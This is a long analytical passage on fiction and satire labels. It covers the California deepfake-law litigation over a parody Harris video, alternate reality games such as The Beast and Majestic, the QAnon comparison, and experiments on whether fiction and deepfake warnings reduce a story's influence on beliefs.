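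Later labels were better placed. Garrett and colleagues mention that Google News marked some satirical items, including the *New Yorker*'s Borowitz Report. In 2021 Facebook began testing a "satire page" label on posts from satirical pages in the United States. X, formerly Twitter, introduced a label for parody accounts in January 2025, and that April it began requiring these accounts to start their names with a word like "parody" or "fake". The naming rule is particularly helpful for screenshots of posts, which usually include the account's name.

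All these labels are attached to a page, an account or a link. They work when a platform can trace a post to its source and show the label again each time someone shares it. If a user downloads a video and uploads it as their own, it appears as a new post from an ordinary account, and the platform would have to recognise the copy to restore the label. A label inside the video would survive, at least until someone cropped it out, but satirists like that kind of label least.

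### The Harris video

On 26 July 2024, five days after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election, Christopher Kohls posted a fake advertisement for Kamala Harris. Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, combined pictures from a real Harris advertisement with an AI-generated copy of her voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent Kohls, reports that the copied voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled the post a parody.

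Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video that evening without repeating the word "parody". He wrote only that it was amazing, with a laughing emoji. Within days his post had over 100 million views. The Associated Press noted that users could click through to Kohls's original post to find the label, but Musk gave them no reason to do so. Some of the volunteers who write corrections on X proposed adding one, but none had appeared as of that Sunday afternoon.

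The video was separated from its label in a single step, on the same platform, by someone who had probably seen both. This is the weakness of putting a fiction label in the text of a post. Musk's laughing emoji and Harris's absurd apparent confessions were frame markers of a sort. We don't know how many viewers recognised them, since no survey of the people who saw his post seems to exist and the view count measures only exposure.

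California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). On 17 September, Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed deceptive election material, and AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms. Kohls sued within minutes.

AB 2839 covered digitally created or altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election. It allowed satire and parody if they carried a notice that the media had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In videos, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, so Musk could not have shared the video without it.

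The wording was a rather good label. It disclosed that the material was altered and that the purpose was humorous, and this kind of explanation seems to have helped in Garrett and Poulsen's experiments. AB 2655 would have required platforms to attach a poorer notice to some posts, stating that the material had been manipulated and was not authentic, without giving a reason. The law exempted satire, but platforms would have had to decide for themselves what counted as satire.

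### What the court decided

On 2 October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, temporarily blocked most of AB 2839. The Babylon Bee and others later joined the case. On 29 August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California barred the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). The order protects only them, although its reasoning would apply to other satirists too.

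Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he objected that the law punished false material that hurt a candidate and not false material that flattered one, and that it let almost any recipient sue. He also found its standard for harm too vague, because a fake clip of a politician calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

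Mendez was equally critical of the required notice, which would fill the entire screen in many videos. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez replied that the law would then single out humour for labelling while requiring no label on material meant to deceive people.

California argued that the plaintiffs' humorous videos did not look authentic and so fell outside the law. The satirists needed to show that the law threatened them, so they argued that ordinary people mistook their work for the real thing, and the court agreed. Earlier in the case, the state had said that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. The court's finding confirms that some people were fooled, but the case is no guide to how many, because each side took the position that suited its legal argument.

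Mendez also thought that California could have relied on counterspeech. He cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, that Community Notes (volunteer corrections on X) and the chatbot Grok already offered solutions on a large scale. But no note had appeared on Musk's post of the Harris video by the time tens of millions of people had seen it. Garrett and Poulsen's result for warnings from other users isn't encouraging either, though a note that gives an explanation and links to the original may work better than a bare warning. According to the *Answering Brief of Appellees* by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, Ayers also listed a note by the person who posted the material as useful counterspeech. Of these options, such a note is the most similar to the label that did best in the experiments.

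California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839, but it did appeal the one on AB 2655, which Mendez had struck down separately because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs filed their answer in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 11 March 2026, and no decision has been reported. That appeal concerns what platforms must do, so a win for California would not bring back the caption requirement for satirists. But it would end the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against platforms and reopen the constitutional arguments against that law. Fox News reported that in January 2026 another federal court blocked a similar law in Hawaii, in a case also brought by The Babylon Bee.

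### The Onion goes to court

The Onion made the fullest argument against disclaimers in a case about a parody Facebook page. In March 2016, Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, set up a page that looked like the local police department's. Its slogan was "We no crime," and one post advertised a job for which minorities were encouraged not to apply. Eleven people called the police about the page, and Novak took it down after about twelve hours. He was later arrested and spent four days in jail, but a jury acquitted him. He sued, but a federal appeals court held that the officers were immune, partly because he had deleted comments identifying the page as a fake.

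In October 2022 The Onion filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to hear *Novak v. Parma*. It objected to any suggestion that parodists are safe only if they "pop the balloon in advance". The Onion argued that parody imitates something serious so closely that readers at first accept it. They then notice the absurdity, realise that they had trusted the form alone, and become a little more sceptical of the real thing. A disclaimer at the top prevents the initial acceptance, and therefore the realisation that follows. The brief demonstrates this on its own readers by opening in the voice of a solemn legal document and claiming that The Onion has 4.3 trillion daily readers. The Onion added that courts should judge parody by what a reasonable reader would understand, and that such a reader needs no disclaimer. The Supreme Court declined the case in February 2023.

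This account explains well why some jokes have to be presented as if they were serious, and it resembles Roscoe and Hight's point that a hoax works as criticism only once the audience finds out. But it assumes a reader who has the whole parody and reaches the absurd part. Someone who sees only a cropped headline may never get past the first step, believing it, and a disclaimer can't spoil a discovery that this reader would not have made.

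The experiments show that a humour label reduces mistaken belief, but they do not report whether people still laughed, so they answer the brief only in part. In the study of Colbert, viewers who disagreed about whether he was joking found him about equally funny, which suggests that recognising the satire may matter less to amusement than The Onion supposes. But nobody in that study saw a disclaimer, and Colbert's style was broader than a deadpan headline.

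One finding supports the satirists. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that people valued the warning but were less willing to share stories labelled as satire and considered the source less credible. A site that depends on shared links could lose readers and money. Part of that loss would come from people who had wanted to share the story as news, and an honest satirist should not regret losing those shares. It is unclear from the experiments how large that part was.

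Much also depends on where the label goes. Kohls voluntarily put "parody" on his post and evidently didn't think the word ruined the video for his followers, but he objected to covering the picture with it. There are many options between a word in a title and a notice that fills the screen, and EU law allows satirical works a less intrusive disclosure. A platform could also leave the original post alone and add the publisher's own description only when someone else shares it. Readers who went to the satirist's page would then see the joke without an added label, and Musk's followers would have seen the word "parody" beside the video.

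## What happens when a fiction denies that it is fiction?

The Onion objected to having to announce a joke in advance. The makers of some alternate reality games, in which players find and piece together a scattered story, went further and denied that there was a game.

### A murder in 2142

The first successful alternate reality game (ARG) began in the spring of 2001 with a credit on the poster for Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* The poster listed a fictional "Sentient Machine Therapist", Jeanine Salla, among the real names. Hon (2020), in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon*, recalls that a film news site published a tip to search for her name on Google. The search led to Salla's home page, and from there to more than twenty sites and phone numbers, including police pages, online shops and hacked blogs. The sites had 25 million hits by the end of the day. The tip supposedly came from a reader,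 but the designers later more or less admitted that they had sent it.

Microsoft had made the sites to promote the film. Their story was about the death of Evan Chan in a future full of intelligent machines. The game had no official name, but its designers called it The Beast. Its puzzles required knowledge of subjects as varied as lute notation and Enigma codes, so players had to work together. The largest group of players, the Cloudmakers, named itself after a boat in the story.

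The websites for The Beast appeared with no acknowledgement that they were fictional, according to the Peabody Awards' *The Beast, A.I. Transmedia Experience (2001)*. The Electronic Literature Organization's *The Beast* (2005) adds that the makers declared "this is not a game". The designers, whom players called puppetmasters, stayed out of sight.

"This is not a game" became a rule for later games, and it ruled out corrections as well as disclaimers. Hon was the lead designer of one such game, *Perplex City*. When his team made a mistake, they tried not to edit the website, because an edit would show that it was a game. Instead, they invented a new storyline to explain the mistake.

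### Pretending to believe

Newspapers praised The Beast for its realism and warned that people might take it for fact. The game researcher McGonigal, in *A Real Little Game*, argues that this warning underestimates the players. She accepts that such games hide the messages that would normally signal "This is play", in Bateson's phrase. But in her view players perform belief, acting as though the story were real because that makes the game more fun, while knowing all along that it isn't.

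Her best evidence is what players did when the illusion broke. Within two weeks of the launch, a player calling himself Monkey Stan looked up who had registered one of the sites. The designers had carelessly registered them all under the same name, so he got a list of 22. Players had found only six of these by following clues. Many of the others were annoyed and asked people not to peek behind the curtain. One compared the lookup to reading ahead in a novel. People who thought the sites were real would hardly have complained that he had spoiled the story. When players later traced the game to Microsoft, they were appalled for a few hours and then agreed to ignore it.

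On another occasion, players rang a number and reached a live person, a character named Mike Royal who worked as a security guard. Nobody had answered the game's earlier numbers in person, so some players thought they had bothered a stranger by mistake. The game's most realistic moment made them suspect they had left it, which suggests they had regarded everything else as fiction.

McGonigal's account is persuasive about committed players but offers little evidence about anyone else. She relied mainly on the Cloudmakers, a group of nearly 8,000 who discussed The Beast as a game every day, but she puts the total number of players at more than a million. Someone who came across Salla's home page, was puzzled by it and left would not have written anything for McGonigal to study.

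Two of McGonigal's other examples fit her argument less well. The designers set up an email account in the name of Doug Zartman, a real Microsoft executive, and leaked hints to the password. Several players broke in but kept quiet. Elan Lee, the lead designer, supposed they thought they had "accidentally done something real". McGonigal concludes that players respected the boundary between the game and reality. But if Lee was right, these players noticed the boundary only after breaking into what they took to be a real man's email.

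At a live event, one player followed an actor home until the actor had to break character and ask him to stop. Whatever the player believed, the actor had a stranger following him. The player never told the other players. McGonigal thinks he was protecting their enjoyment, though he may just have been embarrassed.

### People who never agreed to play

The game designer Berkowitz (2021) writes in *QAnon resembles the games I design* that "play requires an agreement to play" and that without one it is just manipulation. McGonigal (2008), in *The Puppet Master Problem*, quotes a similar view from the play theorist Roger Caillois, that players must be free to leave whenever they please. People who stumble on a piece of a game without recognising it cannot choose to leave. In Goffman's terms, the game is a fabrication for these people, though it is a keying for the Cloudmakers.

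People can also become part of a game without noticing. In January 2002 a team in San Francisco was playing the Go Game, which sends players on missions around a city and plants actors to help them. The team had to hang a banner from an overpass, and in a hotel lobby they mistook an employee for one of the actors. He declined to help, but the team knew that actors sometimes pretended to be reluctant, so they kept asking until he let them out through a staff exit. McGonigal had written that day's game, and it included no actor at the hotel.

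She tells this as a happy accident, and the players were delighted when they found out. But they had sincerely believed something false, rather than performing belief. They took a real person for part of the fiction, the reverse of the mistake radio listeners made in 1938, and treated his refusal as part of the act. A game that hides its boundaries can therefore cause trouble for outsiders even when every player knows it is a game.

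### Majestic on the telephone

Electronic Arts (EA) seemed to have solved the problem of consent with *Majestic*, a conspiracy thriller launched in July 2001. Players subscribed for about ten dollars a month and gave their contact details, which the game used to phone, fax, email and message them. The story opened with a fire at Anim-X, the studio that had supposedly made the game, and an announcement that *Majestic* had been suspended.

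New subscribers to *Majestic* had to agree to many disclaimers, according to a September 2001 review by GamesFirst. EA asked people with children at home not to let the game call them. If subscribers chose to receive warnings, a woman's voice announced before each recording that the call came from the video game *Majestic*, and faxes carried a small notice at the top.

This was a good fiction label. It came with every message, so nobody could miss it by arriving late, and it identified the game by name. But the subscriber decided whether to use it, and the people who most needed it were those who shared the subscriber's phone. In a comment on The Obscuritory's *Majestic*, a history of the game, one player recalls that the game left a death threat on his phone. His girlfriend heard it and called him in a panic, and it took him hours to convince her that it was only a game. This is a single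 anonymous recollection, and he doesn't mention whether he had turned the warnings on. If he hadn't, she heard the threat without any notice that it was fictional.

In the Los Angeles Times' *He Knows Where You Live*, *Majestic*'s creator, Neil Young, explains that a "signal cue", such as a phone call or a fax from a familiar game, would prompt players to switch into story mode. This could work only for someone who knew the game. EA could have protected others in the house by turning the warning on by default and letting subscribers who lived alone switch it off.

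The game also reached people who had no connection to its subscribers. In Salon's *Paranoia for fun and profit* (2001), the interviewer mentioned a player who called Sandia Laboratories, a real government research centre, because *Majestic* linked to its website. Young laughed, said "Bad! Bad!" and explained that his team had changed the link. The team had also asked games journalists to play along with the story about Anim-X, and they did so to such an extent that an industry critics' award for best original product went to Anim-X rather than the studio that had made the game.

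EA suspended *Majestic* on 11 September 2001, the day of the terrorist attacks in the United States, because it was worried about distressing people. Young had already kept air disasters out of the plot because he did not want to mix a tragedy with entertainment. Since the story had begun with a false suspension, subscribers had some reason to doubt the real one, though they could check it in the press. The game returned about a week later, and Game Developer's *Majestic is Back On-Line* (2001) reports that players had to opt in again when they felt ready. EA evidently recognised that people who had agreed to frightening phone calls in August might no longer want them.

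### A beekeeper's website

Players of *I Love Bees*, a 2004 game that promoted the video game *Halo 2*, were not asked to sign up. McGonigal (2007), its lead community designer, describes it in *Why I Love Bees*. A web address flickered across the final frames of a *Halo 2* trailer and led to the site of an amateur beekeeper named Margaret, which seemed to have been hacked. Margaret's niece Dana asked visitors for help and exchanged nearly a hundred emails with players before disappearing.

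Visitors who came from the trailer knew the site was connected with a game about alien wars, but anyone looking for honey recipes saw only a beekeeper in trouble. McGonigal estimates that the game had 600,000 players, about a fifth of them aged 18 or under. 42 Entertainment's *I love bees*, a page by the company that made the game, claims three million. Neither figure shows how many visitors thought Dana needed help.

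In place of the recipes, the site listed 210 pairs of map coordinates, each with a time of day. Players spent two weeks looking for a code in them before concluding that they were just meant to turn up at those places. On 24 August, groups gathered at nearly all the locations and told curious passers-by, "We're playing a game." The players supplied the fiction label that the makers had withheld, and this apparently didn't spoil the game for them.

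Much of the story then came through payphones, where players spoke to operators who played an artificial intelligence. According to Lost Media Wiki's article *I Love Bees*, one person went to a payphone for the game during Hurricane Ivan. There is no reason to think this player mistook the story for fact. Even a perfect fiction label doesn't stop people from taking real risks for a game, so its makers also need to watch what players do.

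### Markers that left the story alone

The Beast had several markers that showed it was fiction without interrupting it. Its lead writer, Sean Stewart, laughed when McGonigal asked about players mistaking it for reality, since it was set in 2142 and had killer robots. The Swedish programme about Barsebäck was also set in the future, but listeners had to catch the date when it was mentioned, whereas visitors to a website can check the date again. Recognising a future date also requires no special knowledge, unlike spotting the flaws in a documentary about mermaids.

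Anyone suspicious enough to check the domain registrations could discover the fiction. Some of The Beast's sites were registered to "Ghaepetto", after the toymaker in *Pinocchio*. People enjoying the story don't see such a record unless they look for it, and the players who objected to Monkey Stan's lookup could have ignored it if he hadn't posted the results. But most people in 2001 would not have known how to look up a registration.

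Player forums were easier to understand. Someone who searched for a character's name could find thousands of people discussing clues and puppetmasters. *I Love Bees (aka the Haunted Apiary)*, a page on the player site Unfiction, lists the game's sponsors and labels it "Commercial". (Unfiction's similar page for *The Beast* mentions *I Love Bees*, so it can't have helped anyone in 2001 in its present form.) Fictional phone numbers also keep players from disturbing the staff of a real laboratory, because a player who calls a number the makers control reaches a recording or an actor.

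Apart from the date, these markers mostly help people who already have doubts, as the phone line did during *Ghostwatch*. They would not have helped the woman who heard the death threat, because she had no reason to search for a game.

Designers can step in when markers fail. In one of Berkowitz's early games, players had to find an easy clue in a basement. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall, and the players decided the clue was behind it. They were picking up crowbars when the staff redirected them. The players knew they were in a game but didn't know where it ended, so they needed someone who had seen the plan to tell them.

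### A witch, a teenager and a ghost town

Other makers denied that their work was fiction without giving the audience a game to play. The website for *The Blair Witch Project*, a 1999 horror film presented as found footage, told the witch's history entirely as fact, according to *Exocog*, a case study of storytelling on the web. The filmmakers also handed out missing-person leaflets for the film's three students, who had the same names as the actors playing them. People who believed the leaflets might have worried about the students or called with information.

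Critics later wrote that the site had fooled "many viewers" or even "millions". McGonigal quotes their claims to show how journalists came to assume that The Beast had fooled people too. None of these claims seems to be based on a survey. Some people certainly believed the story, but buying a cinema ticket does not show that someone believed it, and many who repeated the legend were probably performing belief, as the Cloudmakers did.

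In June 2006 a YouTube channel called lonelygirl15 began posting bedroom videos by a teenager named Bree, a character played by the actress Jessica Rose. Viewers had to find this out for themselves, as they now must with AI-made channels that hide what they are. By September some viewers had traced messages from "Bree" to a Hollywood talent agency, and old photographs of Rose had turned up online. The makers then admitted that the videos were fiction.

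The series nevertheless continued until 2008. One of its writers, Josh Fialkov, told Hon that hundreds of thousands of people were taking part at one stage. When a crew member wandered into the background of a shot by mistake, fans decided that a character was in danger, and the writers later worked the mistake into the plot. The deception helped to attract attention at the start, but the makers may not have needed it for long, since viewers could evidently enjoy hunting for clues without thinking that Bree was real.

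Joseph Matheny helped to create *Ong's Hat*, a story about scientists in a New Jersey ghost town who discovered a way to travel between dimensions. It spread in the late 1980s and the 1990s through documents that looked genuine, and it attracted people who believed in it. When told that it was invented, some assumed that this was an attempt to mislead them, which made the fiction hard to end. Matheny eventually ended the project.

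An author's admission that a story is invented is normally the best fiction label, but it is almost no evidence to people who expect a cover-up, because they would expect him to call the story fiction even if it were true. An author who has spent years insisting that a story is real has also given them good reason to doubt his word.

### QAnon

Game designers noticed a resemblance between these games and QAnon, an American conspiracy theory that began in 2017. An anonymous writer called "Q", supposedly a government insider, posted cryptic hints that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of child-abusing politicians. Followers interpreted the hints together and told newcomers to do their own research. Hon had seen the Cloudmakers take the same pleasure in making connections and being admired for solving something first.

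Hon says that QAnon is not an alternate reality game but has the same appeal, "whether by intention or by coincidence". *QAnon, Ong's Hat, and Robert Anton Wilson* (2021), an article on Matheny's website, is similarly cautious. Berkowitz goes further and writes that Q "specifically followed the model" of such games, but his evidence is the resemblance. The two are similar in structure, but nobody in this debate has shown that Q copied a game, or that playing one made people more likely to join QAnon.

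Comparing the games with QAnon still helps identify what QAnon lacked. Most obviously, the games' players had agreed to play, whereas Q presented the cabal as fact. Many followers acted on it, reporting imaginary crimes to the authorities, and QAnon figures took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The games also had right answers. Berkowitz's players were wrong about the basement wall, and the staff had good reason to stop them. *Perplex City* had a timetable and a $200,000 treasure to be found, and it could have run out of money if players had chased false clues for too long. QAnon had no solution, and a false clue gave followers something new to discuss. In an earlier essay quoted by Boing Boing (2020), Berkowitz called this "guided apophenia", apophenia being the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random information. Followers once read a hidden threat to a Californian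 school festival into a tweet by James Comey, the former head of the FBI. The organisers cancelled the festival because they feared that believers would come to guard it.

The Cloudmakers had moderators, including Hon, who required members to put "SPEC" in the subject line of any speculative message. Readers could then recognise speculation, and members could still suggest anything they liked. QAnon, which was spread over many sites, had no such convention. After the attacks of 11 September, a few Cloudmakers proposed using the group's skills to find out who was responsible. According to Hon, members and moderators quickly rejected the idea as impractical, insensitive and dangerous, contrary to a popular story that the group tried to solve the case. He is defending his own group, but his account fits McGonigal's evidence that the players knew what was part of the game and what was not.

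But tags can get lost. Hon once gave an interview about whether he was behind Cicada 3301, a series of mysterious online puzzles. He and the interviewer both knew they were joking, but the video had no "SPEC" tag, and some viewers took the idea seriously. Cicada 3301 later appeared on a chart of QAnon's supposed connections.

Finally, the games ended. Berkowitz describes designers revealing themselves, meeting the players and answering their questions, which gives even the most absorbed player a clear signal to stop. Q fell silent after the 2020 election without explaining anything. A confession might have persuaded some followers, but the experience of *Ong's Hat* suggests that others would have taken it for another clue.

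## Does knowing that a story is invented stop it changing beliefs?

Some followers of *Ong's Hat* refused to accept that it was fiction. Most audiences will accept that a drama is fiction once somebody tells them, but it can still change what they believe about the real world.

In a hypothetical two-hour film styled as a documentary, a whistleblower reveals that the manufacturer of an invented vaccine called Corvane hid forty cases of heart failure. A character explains that the regulator missed them because regulators approve vaccines without seeing the trial data. The words "This is fiction" stay on screen throughout, and one viewer reads, understands and remembers them. If a friend asks her the next day whether Corvane hurt anybody, she says that no such vaccine exists. If the friend then asks whether regulators look at trial data, she may well say no, although real regulators require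 it. The film may also lead her to put off her own booster.

The caption corrected her belief in the event but not her background beliefs, the general facts and attitudes that a story conveys. A fiction label could hardly mean that all of these are false, since realistic fiction is full of true information. A viewer who rejected every statement in a labelled drama would end up wrong about a great deal. The vaccines in the film, for example, need refrigeration, as real ones do. The makers of *Mermaids* likewise put genuine research on sonar beside an invented sea creature.

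### Learning wrong answers from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested whether readers pick up background facts from fiction. In three experiments, people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then took a general knowledge test after a short delay. They drew on the stories for both right and wrong answers. Reading a story more than once strengthened the effect.

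The readers knew they were drawing on the stories. Yet reading a "fact" in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people rarely gave unless they had read the story. This limits what a fiction label can do. If the viewer of the Corvane film comes to think she has always known that regulators skip the data, reminding her that the film was fiction gives her no reason to reconsider.

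Readers who don't know a fact can sensibly take it from a story, since novelists usually get details such as capital cities right. *Creating illusions of knowledge*, a 2013 study, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Participants answered the questions before they read the errors, and the errors affected their later answers just as much for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't. The errors even affected questions that participants had first answered correctly with the highest confidence, when they had no need to rely on a story.

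Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, then tried to protect readers from errors in stories. In their first experiment, they warned students about errors in fiction, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on the stories. In the second, everyone received a warning, but some read stories written for eleven-year-olds and others read stories at the level of the last year of high school. The easier text did not help either, although it should have left readers more attention for checking.

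Only the third experiment, in which readers had to press a key whenever they detected an error as they read, reduced the problem. Even then, they repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted, according to a summary of the paper by Dreyer (2013). People can evidently check a story against what they know, but they need prompting at almost every statement. A running caption is a much vaguer prompt, because it looks the same when the character misdescribes the regulator as when he correctly explains refrigeration.

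These results extend beyond students reading silently. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger had people listen to the stories as well as read them, and found that healthy older adults also picked up errors. However, Elizabeth Marsh took part in most of this research, so the experiments are not fully independent of one another.

### The same story as fact and as fiction

General knowledge questions are a poor measure of attitudes. The best-known experiments on whether stories change attitudes are in Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They call absorption in a story "transportation" and measured it with fifteen questions on topics such as vivid images, emotion and mind-wandering.

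In the first three experiments, students (97, 69 and 274 respectively) read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some read that it was a short story from a fiction magazine, and others that it was a report from an Ohio newspaper. The fiction label was false, because the story came from a non-fiction book. The students then answered questions about things the story implied but never stated, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

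Labelling the story as fiction made no reliable difference to students' absorption or beliefs. Students who were more absorbed generally held beliefs closer to the story's. In the second experiment, they also marked fewer passages as ringing false, about four on average, compared with more than ten for the less absorbed.

However, about a third of the students in each of these experiments misremembered the label or said they did not know what it was, even though it was at the top of every page in the second and third. The most common error was to report that the events were true after reading that the story was fiction. Some students may have thought the question asked for their own opinion. If they didn't, many had forgotten the label that could have corrected their belief in the event before they even left the room.

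The fourth experiment dealt with this by making students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started, and then giving them the right answer. It had 258 participants and used a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to harm each other. This time only one of the 84 people in the fiction group misreported the label. The story still affected beliefs about loyalty and friendship. People who had read it averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50 for those who had not. Again, the researchers found no difference between readers told the story was fiction and those told it was nonfiction.

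That result is weaker than it sounds, because the study could easily have missed the difference if a fiction label had halved the story's influence. The story's entire effect was 0.25 points. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on the comparison was roughly 0.2 points, calculated from the published figures.

The earlier experiments contain hints of such an effect. Among students in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the murder was real were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients. The difference in the third experiment was in the same direction but just short of statistical significance. In the first, however, readers of the "fiction" thought violence was more common than other readers did. With so many comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

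Distracting readers did clearly weaken a story's effect on their beliefs. Green and Brock asked half the readers of the fourth story to look for words too hard for a child of about ten. These readers became less absorbed, and their beliefs averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for people who read normally. The task removed more than half of the story's influence, and nobody has shown that the word "fiction" reduces it by as much.

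In two experiments reported in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (Chung, Garst and colleagues, 2006), 392 students read a speech presented as either a real event or a dramatic creation. They seemed to examine the speech more critically when they thought it was real, yet it persuaded them about equally under either label. A fiction label may therefore have opposite effects, giving people a reason to discount what they read while also encouraging them to read it less critically.

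Later research supports some of these findings better than others. Appel and Maleckar describe the link between absorption and belief as consistently supported. But the link is weak evidence about whether labelling a story as fiction makes it less persuasive, because a story could persuade absorbed readers more than bored ones and still persuade both groups less when they know it is fiction.

### Two weeks later

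A story's influence might grow over time if people remember the story better than the fiction label. General theories of persuasion predict that it will fade instead. According to these theories, only careful thought produces lasting change, and few people think carefully about characters' passing remarks.

Appel and Richter (2007) tested these competing predictions in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*. Their 81 participants read either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated story. Some answered questions about the claims straight away, and others two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on readers' beliefs immediately and a larger one after the delay.

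Immediately after reading, the participants were also less sure of their answers than people who had read the unrelated story. Two weeks later, they held their altered beliefs as confidently as the other group held theirs. If the Corvane film had the same effect, a viewer who came away with doubts about regulators would be sure of her view by the end of the month.

The evidence that the effect grows over time is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about twenty people, and the researchers tested different people at the two times instead of following the same ones. In the experiments by Marsh and colleagues, the effects after a week were strongest for facts that the first test had also covered, so repeated questioning may explain some of the lasting effect seen in the laboratory. In a review, Green and Appel (2024) say only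 that people are changed "at least temporarily" by their time in a story.

### A confession that never took place

Those experiments used text, and their labels mostly concerned whether a story was invented. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two of their three experiments, Americans recruited online watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. Before watching, some participants read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with an explanation that such videos can show people saying things they never said.

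Afterwards participants rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say", and explained their answers. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The table gives the results for the deepfake in the second experiment. That experiment had 275 participants, including some who watched a genuine recording instead.

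| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 5 of 48 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 32 of 37 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 25 of 40 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 | 16 of 34 |

The specific warning removed about five-eighths of the video's influence, measured against the control group. The rest remained even though participants had been told the confession was fake before they heard it.

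To check whether those people had simply not believed the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who had received one and afterwards called the video a deepfake. Across three experiments, about half of them still used the video as evidence. In the first, 28 of 52 relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second, 21 of 47 did, including some who had seen only the general warning. The third used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat, and 15 of 30 relied on it.

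This "half" needs care because the researchers put "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the explanations. A participant who thought that the video was maybe fake and Carter maybe guilty would count as someone who knew the truth and ignored it, even though those two answers are consistent. A fake confession only removes a reason for thinking a man guilty and doesn't prove him innocent, so the right answer was "impossible to say".

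The warning also differed from a fiction label because it said only that Carter had never spoken those words, not whether he took the money. In the Corvane film, "This is fiction" applies to both the whistleblower's speech and the hidden heart failures. A fiction label might therefore correct the belief that the event happened better than a deepfake warning does.

A more serious difficulty is that Carter is fictional. Participants had to judge him from a video that was fake within the fiction, and some may have lost track of which layer the question was about. People can call Macbeth a murderer while knowing that they are watching a play. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out confusion as an explanation, although none of the written answers showed it.

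The general warning did not make people more convinced that the video was fake, yet it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the ratings of people who watched the genuine recording. Some of a warning's apparent success may therefore come from a general wariness that also leads people to discount true material. Research on AI labels for posts and news has found the same problem.

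Much larger experiments have since repeated the main finding. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. A warning reduced the video's influence, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than a control group that saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half the effect.

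The politician was again fictional, so the difficulty about layers applies to these experiments too. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

### Forgetting the source, or never disbelieving

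One explanation for these findings is that people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget the thing itself. A viewer may remember the claim that regulators skip the trial data but forget that it came from a character in a film. Psychologists call it a sleeper effect when a message gains influence because people have forgotten the reason to discount it.

Source forgetting accounts well for the growth that Appel and Richter found over two weeks. It also fits the one-third of Green and Brock's readers who lost track of the label, and the people who thought they had always known a false fact. But it cannot explain why Marsh's readers used errors they knew came from a story, or why people relied on Carter's confession a few minutes after a warning they still accepted.

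The other explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that people accept a statement at first as part of understanding it, and disbelieving it then takes effort. Absorbed readers have little wish to make that effort, and little in a story meant as entertainment reminds them to. This explains why errors have an immediate effect, why knowing the right answer gives so little protection, and why pressing a key at each error helped when an advance warning had not.

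Two results fit less well with the idea that people believe what they read in stories because disbelief takes effort. If that were the reason, the easier stories in Marsh and Fazio's second experiment should have helped readers disbelieve, but they didn't. Perhaps readers had attention to spare and never thought of using it for checking. Keeping readers busy should also make them believe more, but Green and Brock's readers who were hunting for hard words believed less. They may have taken in less of the story, although they remembered its main facts nearly as well as the other readers.

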